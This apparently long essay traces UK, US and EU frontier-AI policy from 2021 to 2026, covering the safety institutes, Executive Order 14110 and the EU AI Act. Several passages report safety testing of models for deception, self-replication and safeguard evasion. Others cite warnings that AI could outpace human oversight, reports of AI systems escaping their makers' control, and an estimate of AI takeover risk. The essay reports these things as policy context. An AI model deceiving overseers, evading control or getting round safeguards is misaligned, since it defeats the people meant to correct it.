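The second link is the word "frontier". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had worked with GovAI and others on *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that discussed licensing. According to the centre's August update, it presented the paper at 10 Downing Street to Sunak's AI advisers and senior officials from the science department. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, was arranging to work in the department one day a week. In September the government renamed the taskforce and said the summit would concentrate on frontier AI.

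This is the best British evidence of influence in 2023, because the term is distinctive and the presentation was recorded. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the Frontier Model Forum in July, so officials could also have picked up the word "frontier" from the companies. Company staff had also co-written the paper, so its influence may be impossible to separate from theirs.

### Why Sunak acted

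Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run, wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) that Sunak had perhaps less than a year left as prime minister. Gill thought leading the world on AI may have looked to Sunak like his best chance of a legacy, and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill also thought Sunak sincerely believed the subject mattered, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes.

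Brexit may have made a summit more appealing. Britain no longer had a vote on the AI law that the EU was writing, and a summit gave it a way to influence the rules from outside. Gill doubted that Britain could keep this role for long when the United States, the EU and China were all larger powers.

The AI companies had access to Sunak, and his proposed institute posed little risk to them because it would test their models but have no power to forbid a release. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly welcomed it.

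The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk who identifies as an effective altruist, was also modest about the movement's influence. Groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he was not sure they had become better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the danger easier to imagine, which would help explain why ministers responded in 2023 to concerns that had little effect in 2021.

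On this evidence, the funded groups probably had more effect on what the taskforce did than on Sunak's decision to have one.

### The Bletchley summit

A week before the summit, Sunak warned in a speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He also said that a superintelligence might cause human extinction, but that there was no cause for alarm yet. The government published a discussion paper on frontier AI that drew on previously classified material.

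Sunak wanted other governments to use similar language. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was asking them to acknowledge that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not mention extinction.

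At the summit, nine AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The countries commissioned a scientific report on AI risk, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Sunak also made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which he had announced in his speech. He did not propose licensing, and according to Gill, he was reluctant to decide early how to regulate AI.

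### What the institute can do

The institute is a research body inside a government department, and the government said from the start that the institute would not be a regulator. It can ask a company for access to a model, test the model, and report the results to the company and ministers. It has no power to require access or stop a release.

Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, set out four kinds of test:

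- *Misuse.* Testers measure how much a model helps an attacker, especially with chemical and biological weapons or hacking.
- *Societal impacts.* Researchers study how people use AI and how it affects them.
- *Autonomous systems.* Testers look for the ability to self-replicate, deceive people or build more powerful models.
- *Safeguards.* Testers try to get past the protections that developers have added.

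The tests for misuse and for autonomous systems are close to those that Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May 2023. Shevlane's group also wanted the results to determine whether a developer could train or release a model, but Britain did not adopt that requirement.

Voluntary access has worked better than it might sound. Within months of the summit, the institute began testing models before their release. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models, and that the institute used them to look for security flaws. Cavanaugh, a fellow at GovAI, and Singer both think highly of the institute, but companies do have reasons to cooperate with it. It offers skilled testing at public expense, and Mythos is the kind of model a government would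 want to examine for its own defence.

The arrangement still depends on the goodwill of the companies and, increasingly, of the US government. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes the alarm among AI specialists outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model, in 2026. Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. In November 2026 the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

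### Staff, money and findings

Hogarth measured progress partly by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to 168 by January 2024. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May, and it later passed 100 technical staff. AI companies have supplied senior people as well as models. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind to be a research director.

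The original £100 million is the clearest budget figure. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. But the new money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement does not give the institute's share.

The AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the tests showed that publicly available models could supply some knowledge that could be used for harm but struggled in other areas, and that even basic tricks could get past their safeguards. The institute also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use.

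The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the best safeguards had improved. For one kind of biological misuse, experts took about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

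These results come from controlled tasks, and a model that does well on them may still fail in a real attack. They are more useful for comparing successive models, which Britain could not do independently before 2023.

### The incident-reporting proposal

Testing before release cannot catch every problem. In June 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the government to collect reports of problems that occur after release. It noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, while the science department had no reliable way to learn of new ones.

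The centre proposed that the government first report failures in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly cut off someone's benefits. The government would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. Finally, the department would build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a trial database.

This plan is broader and milder than the one Luke Muehlhauser had suggested for the United States. It has little to do with extinction, although the centre's main funder gives money because it is concerned about existential risk. Britain had not made the plan law by the end of 2026. The closest measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. That rule would cover an attack that used AI, but not a benefits system that failed without being attacked.

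### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the Labour government, which had taken office the previous July, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Rachovitsa sees the change as a retreat from AI safety to match the priorities of the new Trump administration. Days before the change, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. She also found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public wording and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare".

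She is right that the remit became narrower, but she overstates how much of the original work this removed. Hogarth had justified his advisory board in 2023 by saying that the risks touched on national security, and his first examples were hacking and biology. The renamed institute kept both subjects, along with research on whether people can keep control of AI systems. It mostly gave up questions about fairness and everyday harm, which critics had accused longtermists of neglecting. On paper, this brought the institute closer to Open Philanthropy's priorities, but the Trump administration's hostility to work on bias is a more likely reason for the change than anything a funder did.

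The new vocabulary spread beyond the institute. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, presented AI as a matter of national security and of greater British control over the technology, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). Here "control" meant control by Britain rather than by other countries.

### ControlAI and the missing bill

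Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no bill followed. In December 2024, ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, began lobbying members of parliament, using the broken promise as its main argument.

Its founder, Andrea Miotti, accused the effective altruism movement's AI branch in 2023 of being subservient to the AI companies. He worked at Conjecture at the time.

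ControlAI's statement for politicians correctly notes that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The statement itself says that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep its promise. An MP could therefore sign it without personally predicting human extinction.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had about three people working on the campaign and had started with no contacts in parliament. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it one of the fastest. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they recommend the campaign to donors who worry about extinction.

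How ControlAI's pace compares with that of other campaigns depends on whether one counts all parliamentarians or only MPs. ControlAI gained signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sit in the House of Commons, so it gained roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in its first year, though its cause was much better known and it had wealthy and famous supporters.

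The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the group's help and proposed it in March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Muehlhauser had suggested a similar off switch in 2023. The campaign's influence on the text is clear, unlike in most of the Washington cases. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

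ControlAI had much less contact with ministers. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The count shows how much easier it was for the companies to get a hearing, but not what anyone discussed or whether the meetings changed a minister's mind.

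In September 2026 Sobel went further and proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British bill to a similar one in the United States. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

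Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill that same month. The committee based its argument on present gaps in the law rather than on superintelligence, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The government responded on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, as the 2023 white paper had.

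### Burnham's call for human control

Manthorpe found that, shortly before Burnham took office in July 2026, AI was not a priority for him. By September, Burnham was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, to be negotiated during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI.

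He based much of this on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

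The fear of losing control of AI, which had been part of the argument in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk, was therefore central to British policy again. Burnham did not mention extinction, and he told the committee that he did not want to suggest "all is doom".

He proposed four principles for an international agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

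The second and third principles match incident reporting and outside evaluation, two of the tools that longtermist-funded groups had promoted. The list includes neither a licence nor a compute threshold. In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister attributes his intervention to the institute, other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had told him they were worried too. He also credits Sunak with creating the institute. Byrne pointed out that his own committee had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier.

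Funded groups may still have had an indirect effect, because they had trained or employed some of the people who built the institute that wrote the letter. But that connection is remote, and the institute could also draw on three years of its own test results.

When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. The government has not set a date for its own law.

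## The US executive order of October 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required American developers of the largest models to report to the government. Britain, by contrast, tested models only with the companies' consent. The order made the proposed compute threshold a rule and remained in force for less than fifteen months. The testing institute that Biden's officials set up the same week still exists but has been renamed twice.

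### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block these uses.

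Companies had to report on three subjects:

- *Training.* They had to describe current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
- *Weights.* These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies had to report who owned and held them and how they guarded them.
- *Test results.* Companies had to report how the model did in red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, and what they had done about the problems.

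The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Companies did not need the government's permission for any of this, so they could report a training run and start it the next day. A company had to report test results showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop the release. The section also set no minimum standard for security. The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so companies that had done no such testing did not have to report results.

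### The thresholds

No test for dangerous abilities works before training, so the order told the Commerce Department to set technical thresholds and update them regularly, and it supplied defaults to use in the meantime. They covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

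The third threshold applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed the cluster, including individuals. They had to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier for Muehlhauser's example, it would take about a month. Under the two general thresholds, a cluster just large enough to be reported could therefore train a reportable model in a few weeks.

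The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was also very high, equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips. The licensing plan that probably came from RAND's Jeff Alstott would have started at about 1,000 advanced chips. The gap would be smaller with newer, faster chips, or if regulators counted less precise arithmetic, which chips perform more quickly, but on any reasonable count the order's threshold would still have been tens of times higher.

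### A law about military supply

Congress had passed no new AI law, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. One section lets the government demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to $10,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both.

The order had to connect AI safety to the purpose of the Defense Production Act, so it described the required reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. This wording fit the rule awkwardly, because the concern was that models might help terrorists, not that AI would be in short supply. But the Act let the government require information from companies immediately, while a licensing system would probably have needed new legislation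 from Congress.

For cloud computing, Biden relied on emergency powers instead. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. He based this on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 and a cloud-computing order President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

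The order's language is poor evidence of what its drafters feared, because its legal basis meant they would have had to write about national defence whether they were worried about Chinese hackers, a pandemic or human extinction.

### What became of the 2023 proposals

| Proposal | Executive order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before training or release (Muehlhauser, RAND plan) | Developers report planned training and test results | Left out |
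| Licence to gather about 1,000 advanced chips (RAND plan) | Owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Weakened |
| 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold (Anderljung and colleagues) | Default threshold for reports | Adopted |
| Outside tests before release (RAND plan, Future of Life Institute) | Developers report test results, and NIST writes guidance | Weakened |
| Strict protection of models against theft (Muehlhauser) | Developers describe the protection they have | Weakened |
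| Cloud companies check who their customers are (Future of Life Institute) | Commerce proposes rules for foreign customers | Adopted in part |
| Incident reports to a regulator (Muehlhauser, Future of Life Institute) | No such duty in section 4.2 | Left out |
| Power to shut down clusters and training runs (Muehlhauser) | No such power in section 4.2 | Left out |

The order did not require licences, as the table shows. Muehlhauser had wanted them mainly because officials would otherwise not know what developers were doing, and the order's compulsory reports did much to solve that problem. But the order gave officials no rules to enforce once they had this information.

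### The evidence of RAND's role

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order. Politico relied partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting in late October, in which Jason Matheny, RAND's president, said that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. The report also said that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules.

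RAND's spokesman said that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), he described RAND's job as researching important topics and sharing the results.

The two accounts differ over how much RAND contributed. Its recommendations could have been anything from a sentence of advice to a page of legal text, and no published draft shows which. Matheny's remark is good evidence because he was speaking to colleagues rather than a reporter, though as head of the institute he may have exaggerated its role. Even by RAND's more modest account, people at an organization with large grants from Open Philanthropy gave recommendations to the White House, which was in a position to use them.

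The plan that probably came from Alstott suggested the same use of the Defense Production Act six months before the order, which strengthens the case. Together, the unusual legal route and the admission are better evidence of influence than anything in the history of the British taskforce or the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

In a September 2024 letter asking RAND to explain its role, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz made the larger claim that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 Senate testimony. The letter does not list the recommendations or match them to clauses in the order. If RAND was already advising the White House when Alstott testified, he may also have been recommending measures he knew were coming. Cruz is a hostile source and not always accurate. He calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies,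 although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he overstates the order's reach by writing that it covers every company that even considers developing an AI model.

### Other sources of the same ideas

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release, share information about risks with governments, and protect unreleased weights. They also agreed to test for weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. The order's interim list of tests closely follows the first four and omits social harms. The testing clause therefore most likely came from these promises, which Biden turned into a duty to report.

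Even so, one of the funded groups had already worked on part of that list. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before the companies made their promises.

The promises contained no compute threshold, no duty to report clusters and no use of the Defense Production Act. Officials had their own precedent for measuring hardware in the export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China based on the chips' speed and how quickly they could exchange data. The cluster threshold uses the same two kinds of measurement.

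However, those controls had some connection to the funders' network. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports, based on documents the newspaper obtained, that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy while Matheny worked at the White House. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls and later the White House's special adviser on AI. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so in this case the donors were not paying for a federal official. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper also notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

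The order's wording is closest to that of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The order's third example of a dangerous ability is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", and the paper had used nearly the same phrase in its own list. Two groups are much less likely to arrive independently at that phrase than at a round number like 10^26. Somebody involved in drafting the order had probably read the paper or talked to someone who had. The phrase may have come through RAND, Buchanan, or one of the companies whose staff co-wrote the paper.

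RAND and its allies probably influenced section 4.2, mostly its legal basis and its focus on computing power. They are less likely to be the reason the section existed. The White House had been negotiating with the companies since the spring and could have demanded their test results without RAND's advice. It is less clear whether the White House would also have asked about planned training runs and the location of large clusters.

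### Civil rights, labour and privacy

Section 4.2 takes up fewer than three of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, citing the Brookings Institution, calls the order the longest ever written. Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than to private companies.

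Safety and security was the first of the order's eight principles. The others were innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order directed the Labor Department to write principles for employers on protecting workers from harm. It also directed other agencies to address discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits, and the budget office to examine how agencies used personal information bought from data brokers.

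Little of the order came from the longtermist-funded proposals. It continued work that Biden's officials had begun before ChatGPT's release, such as the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the order cites. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security, and does not mention extinction.

Vice President Kamala Harris combined the two sets of concerns in speeches around the Bletchley summit. She spoke of "threats to humanity as a whole" and of threats to individuals, communities and institutions. She also took the word "existential" from people who fear human extinction and applied it more broadly, arguing that when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him.

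### Carrying out the order

The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to demand its first reports by the end of January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule. A company would report every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same would apply to large computing clusters, though the proposal raised their minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department took public comments until October but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

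Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. The order did not create the institute, but the institute took on much of the testing work that the order had assigned to NIST. Like its British counterpart, it could not demand a model or stop a release.

In April 2024 the department made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety, to design tests for abilities that concern national security. Christiano had advised the British taskforce and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. In a 2023 podcast he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. Before the appointment, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because they thought his ties to effective altruism could damage the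 agency's objectivity.

The appointment is clear evidence that people from the funders' circle held important posts. As in Britain, it is weaker evidence that the funders got a policy they would not otherwise have had, because few people had experience with this kind of testing. His official task was also narrower than his published concerns, and tests for hacking or biological weapons are useful even to a government that is not worried about an AI takeover.

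In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that year it and the British institute jointly tested new models from both companies before their release. The companies took part voluntarily, so the agreements did not depend on the order.

### The repeal

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The repeal is item (ggg), the 59th entry in the list of Biden measures revoked by section 2 of Executive Order 14148 (statutory notes in CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A second order required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the repealed order (Federal Register, 2025).

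The reporting duty ended with the order, and the Commerce Department never finished its permanent rule. In an April 2024 paper on AI and disinformation, which Cruz's letter quotes, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Members of Congress later introduced several such bills.

An executive order was attractive because it was fast. Biden's officials could impose a reporting rule in 90 days because they did not have to persuade Congress, but this also meant that Trump could cancel it with one line.

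### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute survived because it depended on voluntary agreements and NIST's ordinary powers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but national security remained the center's main subject. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump also directed the center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and in September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

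On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to tests before release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers could see what the underlying model could do. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center had renegotiated the 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities.

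This is a considerable amount of testing, and more than the institute did under Biden. The companies allowed it under the agreements without any legal duty to do so, which supports the view that voluntary access could work. But voluntary testing also depends on the administration's support, which became uncertain during 2026.

Some of the trouble was over leadership. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily.

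Officials also became less willing to make the center's work public. The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. In June the administration told the center to pause its public reports while it carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story.

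Trump had signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. It gave the main role in testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, which were to create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain score becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

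Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier. The order did introduce a new kind of threshold. Biden's was based on the number of operations used to train a model, which outsiders could estimate, and crossing it made reports compulsory. Trump's is based on a model's measured ability, which is closer to the actual danger, but the test is secret and the consequences are voluntary. The new tests also cover only hacking, while Biden's rule included biological weapons and loss of human control.

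Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because its findings help other researchers and have shown American companies security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that the center no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda. The center still published some work, since Khanna's letter cites a July assessment on NIST's website. In it, the American and British institutes found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

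The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate safety pact.

By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still had no permanent director and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics would affect the test results, while others thought being closer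 to the president might bring the center more money and attention. The administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping to the safety pact.

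## How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Union's rules for the most capable models are part of a law, which took three years to pass but is much harder to undo than Biden's executive order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, where national governments vote, and the elected Parliament then each agreed on a version, and negotiators settled the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, but the final Act has a chapter on them, added after a long campaign by the Future of Life Institute and others.

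### A draft that regulated uses

The Commission sorted AI by purpose, proposing to ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and to set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, education and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks things like data, documentation and accuracy. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the high-risk share of all AI at an estimated 10 to 15 percent.

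Regulating AI by its use works for a product with one purpose, such as software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. GPT-3 had no single purpose, so OpenAI could have sold it in Europe without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. If a small firm then built a hiring tool on it, that firm would have been responsible for training data it had never seen. The Commission knew it was leaving general systems out. Council minutes quoted by Schyns record the Commission's view that the Act didn't need to define these systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

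The Future of Life Institute published its first comments, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, in August 2021. But the clearest early warning on record came that October from a human rights group, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which wrote to Brando Benifei, who soon became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. ICCL's *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?* (2021) asks for an outside body to assess every foreseeable use and misuse of "AI systems with indeterminate uses" before anyone deploys them.

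### An exemption and the campaign against it

Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated the first article on general-purpose systems, Article 52a, in November 2021. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and whoever gave it a high-risk purpose would count as its provider and take on all the duties. Some longtermists saw a serious gap, while others thought no rules were better than rules written for a different kind of product.

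The Future of Life Institute set out to reverse the exemption. Its backers included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. It had opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, and its first two staff members there were Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and the researcher Risto Uuk. In *AMA*, a January 2022 question-and-answer thread for effective altruists, they gave their first European priority as reducing "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". They had chosen to work on the Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and might influence others. They also expected to find allies among people worried about discrimination, since bias in a general model can carry over to every product built with it.

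In March the institute offered replacement articles. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), the developer of a general-purpose system would have to:

- meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible;
- assess foreseeable misuse and keep checking for new risks;
- give safety information to companies that build on the system;
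- register the system in a public EU database;
- pass an assessment involving an accredited outside body before sale.

The last duty, like the outside audits that the institute proposed in 2023, comes close to a licence.

The institute argued for these duties mainly on grounds of fairness. It said a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and the large American and Chinese companies that made the models were best placed to find it. If the Act left this work to their customers, small European businesses would take on duties they might be technically unable to meet. The institute took much of this argument from ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published in May, added examples of harm, including extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but did not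 mention extinction.

The institute defined a general-purpose system as one that performs "generally applicable functions such as image/speech recognition", followed by a list of other functions. The Council's texts use almost the same words. The Slovenian draft containing them appeared four months before the institute's March paper, so the institute most likely copied the Council rather than the reverse.

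### The Council postpones the question

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and dropped the exemption. It proposed milder requirements than those for high-risk systems, and developers would check their own compliance. According to Agence Europe, the text that national officials discussed on 17 May included open-source software in its definition of general-purpose AI. Some governments welcomed the change, while others said the Act should not cover general-purpose AI at all.

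The companies opposed the French text. Google told the Commission that it "completely shifts the burden" to developers, and Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft helped create, organized a letter against the proposals. In September the US government sent its own objections, warning that the requirements would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet.

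The institute also worked closely with human rights groups. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) records a joint article by Uuk and Kris Shrishak, who had co-signed the ICCL's letter to Benifei. In October ten organizations signed *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), which asked Parliament to put all the high-risk requirements on developers and leave human oversight and other use-specific matters to the companies deploying the systems. Two of the ten were the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, another non-profit that works on AI governance. The other eight were digital rights and civil liberties groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights. Their letter was about manipulation, bias and discrimination.

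In December 2022 the Council adopted a compromise under which developers of general-purpose systems were no longer exempt. Some high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but only after the Commission had studied the matter, consulted the public and written detailed rules. Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half.

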